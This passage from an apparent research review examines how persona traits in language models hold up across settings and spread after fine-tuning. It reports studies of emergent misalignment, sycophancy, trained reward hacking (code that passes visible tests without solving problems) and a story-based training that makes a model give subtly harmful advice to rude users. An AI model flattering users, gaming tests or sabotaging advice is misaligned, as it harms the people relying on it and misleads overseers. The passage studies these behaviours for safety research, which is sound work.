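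*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds every task around a choice that the trait should settle, so that the trait always has an occasion to show. The personas are simulated users, each with a profile of hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the attribute being tested. A vegan persona, for example, has to choose dishes in a survey, discuss dinner in a chat, order from a restaurant's website and order through a desktop app. About four-fifths of the checks apply simple rules, such as whether the final order contains meat.

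The 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits. These are the median pass rates across the models tested:

| | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food preferences | 81.2% | 49.3% | 68.1% | 73.0% |
| Media preferences | 85.1% | 49.0% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Health habits | 100.0% | 71.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Attitudes to risk | 75.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| Big Five traits | 64.3% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 71.9% |

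Models follow assigned health habits, which include the vegan diet, better than assigned tastes in food. But scores for health habits still fall by almost 29 points from survey to chat, compared with 32 for food, and the category has only 23 tasks. The Big Five traits score lowest in surveys, so personas do not weaken in conversation as a general rule.

Two features of the benchmark exaggerate the fall in food-preference scores. The survey and chat tasks differ, and the chat partner keeps pressing the persona to act out of character, for instance by suggesting salmon to the vegan. The low chat score therefore partly measures how easily the persona gives in.

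Huang and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios matched across all four settings. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about the same in the survey (85.0%) as in chat (85.7%), while the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a gap of 15.7 points. But even Astra passed only 64.3% of the scenarios in all four settings, and Luna passed 37.9%.

These last figures overstate the inconsistency across settings. If Astra's failures in the four settings were unrelated, it would pass all four in only 52% of scenarios. It did so more often, which means its successes tend to recur in the same scenarios. Much of the apparent effect of the setting may also be ordinary variation between runs. Astra's result changed between survey and chat in 19% of scenarios, but when the researchers repeated identical tasks with two other models, 8 to 26% of the results changed, depending on the model and setting.

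### Failure or human-like adaptation

Researchers disagree about whether this variation is a flaw. Han, Kwon and Gratch see it as a strength, citing Whole Trait Theory, in which behaviour shifts with a person's goals. They describe their agents' changes as "coherent adjustments to interactional goals". On this view, an extravert who becomes businesslike in a refund dispute is behaving as people do. Huang and colleagues treat a departure from the persona as an error, because an agent assigned a vegan persona no longer fits it if it orders meat. Wang, Lester and Srivastava also consider the story's influence a problem.

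The case for adaptation is so far mostly an analogy with humans. Han, Kwon and Gratch did not have people do the same four tasks, so they can't show that humans would have changed in the same way or by the same amount. Almost any pattern of variation would fit a theory that expects traits to vary with goals. They acknowledge that further work must establish whether the changes are useful in the way that human changes are.

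Agents in the detective games either solve the case or don't, so the games can test whether the action agents favoured in each story was useful. If it was, sessions with more of that action should succeed more often. In the computer story, agents that read more did succeed more often (a correlation of about 0.34). But in the disease story, agents that talked more did worse in two of the three models, and the same was true of agents that tested more in the diamond story. These are only correlations, and agents may have talked more because they were stuck. Still, the results give little support to the idea that models adapt intelligently. A simpler explanation is that the models reproduce what usually happens in such stories, where doctors consult and detectives examine evidence.

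The dispute also conflates traits that should vary across contexts with traits that should not. An agent that jokes in small talk should not joke the same way with an angry customer. But an agent with a dietary rule should keep to it when someone suggests salmon, because the rule is supposed to apply whenever there is food to choose. Operators therefore have to decide which behaviours should change with the situation and which should stay the same, rather than just ask for "consistency".

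### Too variable and too rigid

A persona may change too much in response to pressures that affect every persona alike and, at the same time, too little in the ways that distinguish one person from another. In the variance decomposition, the context term is then too large and the interaction term too small.

The claim that language models are rigid comes mainly from the Reddit data. Harry and colleagues, who found that people's posts varied mostly within individuals, also sorted the posts into six psychological types. Across three forums, 94.7% of users wrote posts of at least two types. The researchers then gave the six types to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B as profiles and asked 127 questions about opinions and dilemmas. Having any profile changed the answers, but answers under different profiles were very similar, averaging between 0.77 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical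 in meaning.

Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind" and describe the profiles as the states of users seeking help, but the prompt told the model to answer as the person in the profile. The experiment therefore shows that models play an anxious person and a driven one too similarly, not that they ignore a user's anxiety. Even the similarity may be overstated, because two answers to the same question share a subject and will score as similar even if their tone differs.

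In a later paper, Harry and Feng compared the same Reddit users with personas played by Claude Haiku 4.5. They first corrected an error in the human figures, which had put differences between people at about 27% of the variation. Suppose that people did not differ at all. Averages of three posts would still differ by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. Counting that as a difference between people gives a share of

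$$\frac{1/3}{1 + 1/3} = 25\%$$

so nearly all of the 27% could be chance. With the correction, the share for the Big Five fell to about 1%. For fixed personas it was 91%, or 80% when the prompt also named the context.

The gap is enormous, but people and the model were measured differently. Errors in scoring short posts lower the human share, while the model rated its own behaviour after reading a description of its character. Fleeson's weekly averages show that people do have stable personalities, so the corrected human share of 1% probably means that three posts scored in this way can't detect them. It is more believable that the model's share is higher than that the gap is this large.

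Harry and Feng also argue that no amount of detail in a fixed persona will solve the problem. Two distrustful people may react differently to the same doctor, and a model given only a description of what they have in common cannot reproduce the difference. It can only predict how a distrustful person would typically react. Their proof assumes that the description leaves out how the particular person behaves from one situation to the next. An operator inventing a character can include this information, for example by writing that the character is talkative with strangers and terse with her boss.

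### Personalities that change with the role

Harry and Feng propose something similar for simulated populations. Each simulated person has a set of identities, such as parent, employee or friend, instead of one fixed persona, and the situation determines which identity the model plays. In their test on the Reddit data, this reduced the share of variation that came from differences between people from 91% to about 29%, much closer to the human figure. But the simulated people were no better at reproducing the reactions of the particular individuals they stood for, and the correlation between simulated and real reactions was close to zero with either design.

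A second test used a published survey of how Black adults in the United States responded to advertisements for a clinical trial. Making the model play a medical sceptic lowered its ratings of an advertisement's appeal by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. But changing the persona with the situation did not reproduce the survey's main finding, that people with high or low trust in the health system responded less well to one advertisement than people with moderate trust.

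*Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) proposes that assistants change both their role and the strength of their personality to suit the task. A health-coaching agent might be an organised planner while the user sets goals, a cheerleader when they make progress and a patient tutor when they ask for an explanation. It would leave out the friendly chat when giving an urgent medical reminder. The paper is a design sketch with no experiment of its own, but it cites some encouraging earlier results. In one study, people enjoyed a voice assistant more when it changed roles with the task, and trusted it no less. In another, users doing goal-oriented tasks were more pleased with a moderate display of personality than with a weak or strong one.

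The proposal would replace a single adjective with if-then patterns that the operator chooses. That makes stability easier to test, because the operator can check whether the agent is brief in every urgent reminder and encouraging in every progress report, instead of asking whether it is equally "warm" in both. Rahman and Desai's scheme adjusts roles and tone, but the operator would still have to state separately what must not change when the agent switches from tutor to cheerleader, such as telling a user that the diet isn't working.

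## Traits trained in one subject area and tested in others

A persona assigned in a prompt lasts only as long as that prompt is in use. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which stay the same in every later conversation, but the trained trait may still appear only in some subject areas.

The most direct way to test whether a trait carries over between subjects is to train it on examples from one subject area, then count how often it appears in that area and in others. Researchers have mostly done this with bad traits, because of a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on programming answers containing security holes. The model then gave harmful replies to messages unrelated to code, such as "I am bored", and according to Marks and colleagues it expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. This was the first case of emergent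 misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The size of the effect varies with the question asked, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100.

### A line between two subject areas

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trait trained in one subject area carries over to others. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two traits, unsafe advice or sycophancy. The training examples for unsafe advice were dangerous answers to questions about either medicine or extreme sports. One tells a novice skateboarder to start with flights of stairs, the bigger the better, and to skip protective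 gear. The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the training area, and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself repairs, social advice and whichever of medicine and extreme sports they had not used for training. The examples for sycophancy came from law or medicine, and the tests also covered finance, security and sport. A judge model classified every reply, and a model's rate in an area is the share of its replies there that showed the trait.

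They repeated the training many times with different settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, by a factor of about a million. As a result, some versions learned almost nothing, while others gave unsafe answers up to 98% of the time.

The rates in two areas turned out to lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The relationship is

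$$\text{probit}(\text{out-of-domain rate}) = a + b \times \text{probit}(\text{in-domain rate})$$

The intercept $a$ gives the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. The slope $b$ is how fast the trait grows in other areas as the model learns it in the training area. For a trait trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 when training changed only the first three of the model's layers (the successive stages in which it processes text) and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The table below uses these slopes with an assumed intercept of −0.5.

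| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate if b = 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate if b = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

For the third row, with a slope of 0.63, the probit of 84% is 0.99, so the out-of-domain probit is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.99 = 0.12, which corresponds to 55%.

Such a line would arise if training raised a single quantity, say recklessness, and every question had a threshold above which the model answers it dangerously. Suppose the thresholds in each area follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. At recklessness $t$, the share of unsafe answers in an area is $\Phi((t-m)/s)$. Eliminating $t$ from the equations for two areas gives

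$$b = \frac{s_{\text{in}}}{s_{\text{out}}}, \qquad a = \frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{out}}}$$

A negative intercept then means that a model must be more reckless to get a typical out-of-domain question wrong than a typical in-domain one. A single quantity that shows more readily in some situations than in others is close to what psychologists call a trait. However, the experiments almost guarantee this result, because the versions of a model differ mainly in how thoroughly they have learned the same behavior.

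When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation in out-of-domain rates (R² ≥ 0.9) for 14 pairs of areas, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy trained on law. The correlations were therefore about 0.95 or higher, so these models had very high rank-order consistency, even where the trait was much weaker outside the training area. But models are easy to rank when some are harmless and others are nearly always harmful. Models that differ as little as today's commercial assistants might keep their order much less consistently.

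### Predicting a model that was not in the data

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line would also fit a model that wasn't used to draw it. They left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the omitted model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. They also left out a whole family of models, which matters because two of the five were versions of Qwen2.5.

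| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R², one family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Typical error, one model left out | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Tests with a negative R², one model left out | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |

A negative R² means the line predicted worse than the missing model's own average would have. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B, trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, with an R² of −6.81. Its unsafe rate in cooking hardly varied between versions, so even moderate errors were large compared with that variation. OLMo also had an unusually low slope from extreme sports to medicine, 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

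The typical errors for the two traits are almost the same in percentage points, so the higher R² for sycophancy probably comes more from a wider range of rates than from better predictions. With an error of 10 points, an operator can predict whether a problem will spread, but not whether the rate in a new area will be 2% or 12%, a difference that matters a great deal for medical advice.

The slope and intercept of the line differ between pairs of subject areas, and nobody can yet calculate them without training some models and testing them in both areas. An operator can use a line fitted to other models, but only for a pair that someone has already measured.

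### Sycophancy spreads almost completely

Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the subject used for training. A model that learned to flatter users about law 84% of the time would also flatter them about finance roughly 84% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads to new subjects more easily than unsafe advice does.

Sycophancy may have carried over between subjects because the questions share a format. In the sample training examples for both law and medicine, the user gives a first name, states a false belief and waits for a reaction, and the model agrees enthusiastically. "Jason" believes that a company should answer a legal threat by handing over all its confidential information, and "David" believes that he can treat high blood sugar by lowering his insulin. All the sycophancy questions, for training and testing, came from a single earlier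 project. If the questions in the other areas have the same format, a model could learn to agree with any such message, almost regardless of subject. The unsafe-advice tests were more varied, since a language model wrote new questions for four of the areas.

Sycophancy spread almost completely between subject areas with similar prompts, but that doesn't show that sycophancy learned from one kind of conversation will appear in another. An operator's users rarely state a false belief as plainly as those prompts do. They mention it while asking about something else, or repeat it more angrily after a correction.

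### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two standard methods of gentler training on Qwen2.5-14B to limit the unwanted spread of a trait. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model, and weight decay pulls parameters towards zero. Neither changed the slope by more than 0.13. Gentler training made the model less unsafe in cooking only by making it less unsafe in medicine too, so it does not help someone who wants to keep what the model learned in the training area.

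The slope changed with the choice of layers to train. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subject areas, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within single models. When OLMo was trained on medical examples and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three.

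A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, as the first row of the table of rates shows. With the same intercept, the shallower line gives a higher out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is under 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared versions whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Training the last layers instead of the first reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points over all 1,450 comparisons, but by 28 points in the 376 where both versions had an in-domain rate of at least 50%. So the method reduces spread for traits that the model has learned thoroughly.

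Sycophancy stayed at nearly equal rates whichever layers the researchers trained. But when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages, training early layers again gave steeper slopes than training late ones. Reading comprehension isn't a personality trait, so the effect may be a general feature of fine-tuning.

An operator who wants warmth to spread might instead try training the early layers. But none of these experiments involved training warmth, and the sycophancy result suggests that the choice of layers might not matter.

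### How much spreads depends on what counts

The figures for unsafe advice come from a judge model that defines "unsafe" broadly, as any advice that could plausibly lead to harm, including false reassurance about a worrying symptom. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored more than half a million of the same replies with a different judge, using the stricter scoring from the original work on emergent misalignment. The share of bad replies fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The linear relationship held, with a broadly similar slope, but the highest rate for any version in do-it-yourself advice was now 17.5%. There is thus good evidence that training on bad medical advice makes a model careless in other subjects, but much less evidence that it makes the model hostile.

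The same distinction helps explain why Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training on incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, a result that otherwise looks contradictory. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three areas (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one and one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers from one area and tested the models in others. Training on the evil answers produced far more misalignment than training on plain incorrect advice.

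Su and colleagues conclude that a trained character spreads further than trained errors. However, their misalignment score counts only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or plainly unethical acts. Merely incorrect replies score zero. Training on openly malicious examples will naturally raise this score more, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether carelessness spreads. The study's test of general knowledge is more convincing. Training on wrong advice lowered the models' scores on it, while training on evil answers left them almost unchanged, so general damage can't explain the new behaviour of the models trained on evil answers.

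In both models, sycophancy and fabrication also scored considerably higher than malice across the three areas. This fits the near-complete spread of sycophancy that Mukherjee and colleagues found, but a trait may score high in a new area either because it spread well or because the model learned it better to begin with. Safety training works directly against malice, so a model might express less of it even in the training area. To tell these explanations apart, Su and colleagues would have to compare each score with the trait's score in the training area, as the probit line does.

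### Ordinary text

Many operators train a model further on text from their own field, which might unintentionally change its character. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of Llama-3-8B on 11 different mixtures of text, each about 69 million tokens long. The "legal analyst" was trained on court opinions, the "business advisor" on company emails and two discussion sites, and the "literary classicist" on old books. The researchers then gave all 11 models a Big Five questionnaire with about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

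| Trait | Original model | Lowest variant | Highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (legal analyst) | 3.27 (health advisor) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (cultural scholar) | 3.46 (health advisor) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two technical variants) | 3.16 (two variants) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (legal analyst) | 3.14 (scientific mathematician) |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (literary classicist) | 3.15 (health advisor) |

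The scores only weakly support the paper's conclusion that domain text gives models stable and distinct personalities. Every score is near 3, the middle of the scale, where a model whose answers depended little on the statements would also tend to score. If each trait has about 200 items, the spread of the answers implies a sampling error of about 0.09 per score. The highest and lowest scores of eleven identical models would then differ by nearly 0.3, which is the range found for agreeableness. The ranges for openness and conscientiousness are wider and harder to explain by chance.

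The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues link extraversion to the share of commands in the training text, but across the 11 variants the two are negatively correlated, at about −0.3. The mathematician variant, whose text has by far the most commands, is slightly less extraverted than average.

On a self-report questionnaire, all 11 variants scored lower on extraversion than the original model, including those trained on sociable material such as emails and forum posts. This gives operators a reason to repeat their tests after training a model on more ordinary text. The experiment did not test whether the variants' traits hold from one subject to another, since each variant completed only one questionnaire.

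### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues may explain why training a language model on bad medical advice affects what it says about cooking. On this account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

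The invented numbers below show how narrow examples could produce broad changes in this way. Suppose the model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant's character. Under the first, the Assistant is decent and gives a harmful answer to a medical question 1% of the time. Under the other two, it does so 50% of the time. Each harmful example multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that such a character would have written that example.

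| Character | Before training | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 98.9% | 64% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful only in medicine | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Harmful everywhere | 1.0% | 32% | 88% | 91% |

The examples quickly rule out the decent assistant, but they can't separate the character who is harmful everywhere from the specialist, because both are equally likely to give harmful medical answers. The character who is harmful everywhere therefore stays ten times as likely as the specialist, as it was at the start. Whether a trait spreads depends on what the model learned about people in pretraining. If people who flatter clients about law usually flatter them about money too, sycophancy should spread almost completely. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

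Two of the results they cite fit the account well. A model trained on old-fashioned bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The examples didn't mention states, but someone who uses those names probably lives in that century. Training on insecure code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned when the requests in the examples explicitly ask for such code, which makes writing it evidence of obedience rather than malice.

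The slopes are harder to explain on this account. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same kinds of examples whichever layers they trained, so the examples were equally good evidence about a character. Yet the trait spread much further when they trained the early layers. A character who was equally reckless everywhere would also show the trait at equal rates in all areas, which fits the results for sycophancy but not for unsafe advice. Defenders of the account can reply that a reckless person may be more reckless about some things than others, or that the later layers have little influence over which character the model plays. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would have allowed anyone to predict a slope of 0.37.

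### Closeness to the training examples

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve character, is that a model trained to answer certain prompts harmfully also answers other prompts harmfully to the extent that they resemble the training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity on each prompt and measured its distance from the average for the training examples. After training, prompts that had been closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data.

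The evidence for the account is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and correlated the averages of groups of up to 20. Averages correlate more strongly than single cases, as Epstein showed for people. For three of the four training sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which by itself gives a model more room to do harm. Open-endedness can't explain the result for the fourth set, insecure code.

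The researchers also rewrote the same training content in other formats. In one case, they turned advice about giving blood into a computer program that calculates whether someone may donate. Changes of this kind cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. This may be because a program is much less like the everyday questions in the test. The drop is harder to explain by the kind of character the training content suggests, since someone who gives dangerous medical advice doesn't seem much less dangerous for putting it into code.

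Their most direct challenge to the persona account is a comparison between trained models and models prompted to be evil. If training had switched the model to an evil character, both kinds of model should misbehave in the same subject areas. In the trained models, harm decreased with distance from the training subject, with an average correlation of −0.75 over four models. The average for the prompted models was −0.08, but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so prompted evil had no typical pattern. The comparison rules out the simplest version of the persona account, in which training switches the model to a character who is evil in every subject. The results are still consistent with a character who is careless mainly when giving advice.

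Zhang and colleagues raise a different possibility, that fine-tuning partly overwrites the model's earlier safety training. They trained models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question from a public chemistry forum. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. The people who wrote the highest-voted answers were presumably not malicious, so their answers gave no evidence of a bad character. But like the other training sets, these answers differed from the careful replies of an assistant. Consistent with this explanation, the fine-tuned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the model had before any assistant training, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

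The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) are the hardest for any one of these accounts to explain. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about medicine, coding, finance, home safety, cooking and personal administration, none of which repeated a situation from the stories. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in under 1% of conversations.

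The model's if-then pattern spread to new subjects with the same condition attached. An operator who tested it only with polite users would have found nothing wrong in any of the six areas.

The paper notes that this result may conflict with the persona selection model. A model that writes a story about a vengeful adviser at a user's request has behaved like a storyteller, which is no obvious evidence that the model itself is vengeful. Surface resemblance doesn't explain the result either, because a third-person story looks very different from a chat. But the advisers' character did affect what the model learned. When polite, helpful advisers and dismissive ones had different odd habits, such as suddenly mentioning bees or crows, the model mostly picked up the habit of the polite, helpful advisers, who were more like an assistant. It even adopted habits more often from advisers with mugs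 or sweatshirts from elite universities (49.6%) than from those with other universities' mugs (21.7%), although the stories were otherwise the same.

*Story Imprinting* explains this by the similarity between the model's internal state in the story and its state in the later chat. This makes the two kinds of account easier to combine. A trait may spread to situations that resemble the training examples, as Li and colleagues argue, and the model may treat two situations as similar partly because the same kind of person seems to be speaking. If so, a shared role, such as helpful adviser, could cause a trait to spread between subjects that have little else in common.

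### From bad advice to customer service

These are the main combinations for which researchers have trained a trait in one area and reported on it in others:

| Study | Trait | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Unsafe advice | Medicine | Extreme sports, cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Unsafe advice | Extreme sports | Medicine, cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice |
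| Mukherjee and colleagues | Sycophancy | Law | Medicine, finance, security, sport |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Sycophancy | Medicine | Law, finance, security, sport |
| Su and colleagues | Malice, sycophancy, fabrication | Health, careers or car maintenance | The areas not used in training |
| *Story Imprinting* | Sabotage after an insult | Stories about everyday advice | Medicine, coding, finance, home safety, cooking, personal administration |

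No known study directly tests whether a trait trained in customer service carries over to medical or personal use, and none of these studies trained a trait on tutoring. Social advice is the subject closest to personal use, and Mukherjee and colleagues had only 85 test questions for it.

The areas in the table cover different subjects, but in nearly all of them the model does the same task, which is to give advice to someone who asks for it, usually in a single reply. A customer-service agent also applies a refund policy, looks up orders and refuses requests, and a tutor may have to withhold an answer that the student wants. The effect of format in the study by Li and colleagues suggests that a trait could spread less between such different jobs than between medical and cooking advice. An operator who moves a model to a new job will usually also change its system prompt, which may affect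 the trait separately.

Results from training on bad examples may also not predict what happens with good ones. A model that has had safety training rarely gives dangerous advice, so a few thousand dangerous examples differ sharply from its usual behaviour, and training on them may undo a restraint that applied everywhere. Warm examples would differ much less. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), the only study in this group to train a desirable behaviour, taught models to revise a conclusion after someone withdraws the evidence for it. The results were less consistent than in the other studies. The models improved most in the area they had trained on, and the gains elsewhere varied with the pair of areas and the model. Revising a conclusion is partly a reasoning skill, though, so this may not apply to warmth or honesty. Developers who train for good character in all areas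 face a different task, because they can use examples from many areas at once.

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. If that happened to the operator's customer-service model, and sycophancy spreads to other subjects as readily as Mukherjee and colleagues found, the model might flatter patients even if its warmth did not carry over to them.

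The operator could test this with the same method. They would fine-tune half a dozen versions of the model on the same customer-service chats, from very lightly to very thoroughly, and measure warmth and sycophancy in both customer service and medical advice. For each trait, they would then plot the medical-advice scores against the customer-service scores and fit a line. A slope near 0 for warmth would mean that more customer-service training won't make the model warmer when it gives medical advice, so the operator would need medical examples. A slope near 1 for sycophancy would mean that when the model becomes more sycophantic towards customers, it becomes about equally more sycophantic towards patients.

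## Traits trained under one system prompt and tested under others

An operator who fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats will usually put the same system prompt before each chat, such as "You are a friendly agent for a furniture shop". The warmth the model learns may carry over when the operator later gives it a tutoring prompt, or it may appear only under the original prompt. Some behaviours learned under one system prompt appear under almost any other, even one that forbids them, while others disappear as soon as the prompt changes.

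*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an explanation that a model's default persona influences its replies under every prompt, and that a prompt asking for a particular character adds a local persona on top. On this account, training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default persona changes that default, so the new behaviour appears under every prompt, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character mostly changes that character.

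Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt during training. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%. Before this training, the model accepted none under the same prompt, so the instruction weakened the trained behavior but did not remove it.

### Measuring how far a behaviour spreads

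Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts tested. If $B(s)$ is the rate under prompt $s$, and there are $n$ other prompts, the narrowness of training under $s_{\text{tr}}$ is

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

Suppose a model trained under a customer-service prompt flatters users in 70% of its replies under that prompt, 60% under a tutoring prompt, 50% under a companion prompt and 10% under a medical prompt. Narrowness is the rate under the training prompt minus the average under the other three, which is 40%, so it equals 30 points. This figure doesn't show that the model flatters users far more under the tutoring prompt than under the medical one. A narrowness near 0 can mean either that the behaviour spread to every prompt or that the model never learned it.

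Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins (a quirk OpenAI had found in its own models), keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user's wrong sums, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", a string of nonsense, and personas such as a secretary, an angel and an amnesiac.

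Before this training, they had measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They put the prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the model's internal activity at the last token before its reply, and averaged the results into one long list of numbers, $\mu(s)$. The same procedure without an added system prompt gave $\mu_0$, which represents the default persona. The distance between them is

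$$d(s) = 1 - \cos(\mu(s), \mu_0)$$

averaged over the middle layers. It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Behaviours spread more narrowly when the training prompt was further from the default persona. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The correlation also differed between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues say that distance can help rank training prompts but not predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

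If the result holds for ordinary service roles, warmth trained under a bland customer-service prompt should carry over to other jobs more readily than warmth trained under a prompt for a pirate waiter. But the researchers did not train warmth, and all their prompts were short fixed instructions. Real contexts also build up over a conversation or come from a document, and the researchers leave open whether distance matters in the same way there.

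### Replacing internal activity

A chat model's input is the system prompt, then the user's message, then a short marker that opens the model's turn and is the same under every system prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran a trained model and, one layer at a time, replaced its internal activity at either the system prompt or the marker with the untrained model's activity on the same input. If the trained behaviour became rarer, the replaced activity had been contributing to it.

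In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, overwriting the activity at the system prompt greatly reduced the behaviour, while overwriting it at the marker did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under many other prompts too, and there overwriting the marker had the larger effect. Overwriting the marker also reduced reward hacking more in most models, but overwriting the system prompt reduced it more in models where the behaviour was more confined to the training prompt. In the model trained to reward-hack under the helpful-assistant prompt, overwriting the marker at a single middle layer cut the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

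Zhao and colleagues suggest that the default persona acts through the marker and the local persona through the system prompt. The experiment gives good evidence that broad and narrow behaviours depend on different parts of the input. It doesn't show that a persona acts through the marker, because a habit of mentioning goblins at the start of any reply could produce the same pattern without any persona.

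### Moving a prompt towards the default

If distance from the default keeps a behaviour narrow, then reducing that distance should make the behaviour spread. To test this, the researchers trained the model to answer web text under a prompt describing a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" as it would with no system prompt. They then trained one of the behaviours under the playful prompt. For comparison, they made the playful prompt resemble other characters. In one control, they made a prompt about an "echo" of extinct societies, instead of the playful prompt, resemble the amnesiac.

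| Training beforehand | Distance of playful prompt from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful made to resemble default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful made to resemble competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo made to resemble amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

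Making the playful prompt resemble the default reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 26.0 to 5.6 points. The control also reduced it, to 16.9, while hardly changing the distance between the two prompts, so nearly half of the drop might come from any extra training of this kind. The reward-hacking result is clearer, because narrowness vanished in the experiment and rose in the control.

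The goblin result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The playful prompt ended up in almost the same position as the default, yet goblins remained 51.3 points more common under it than under other prompts, so something other than distance must account for the difference.

A model's earlier training can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin trait into a model with no system prompt, and then trained sycophancy under a character prompt, sycophancy's narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. New traits may therefore spread further when an operator starts from an already fine-tuned model instead of the original.

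### Keeping the default persona as it was

The same theory suggests that a trait can be confined by stopping training from changing the default persona. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the model's replies with no system prompt differ more from the original model's. They then trained the goblin and reward-hacking traits under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which both normally spread widely.

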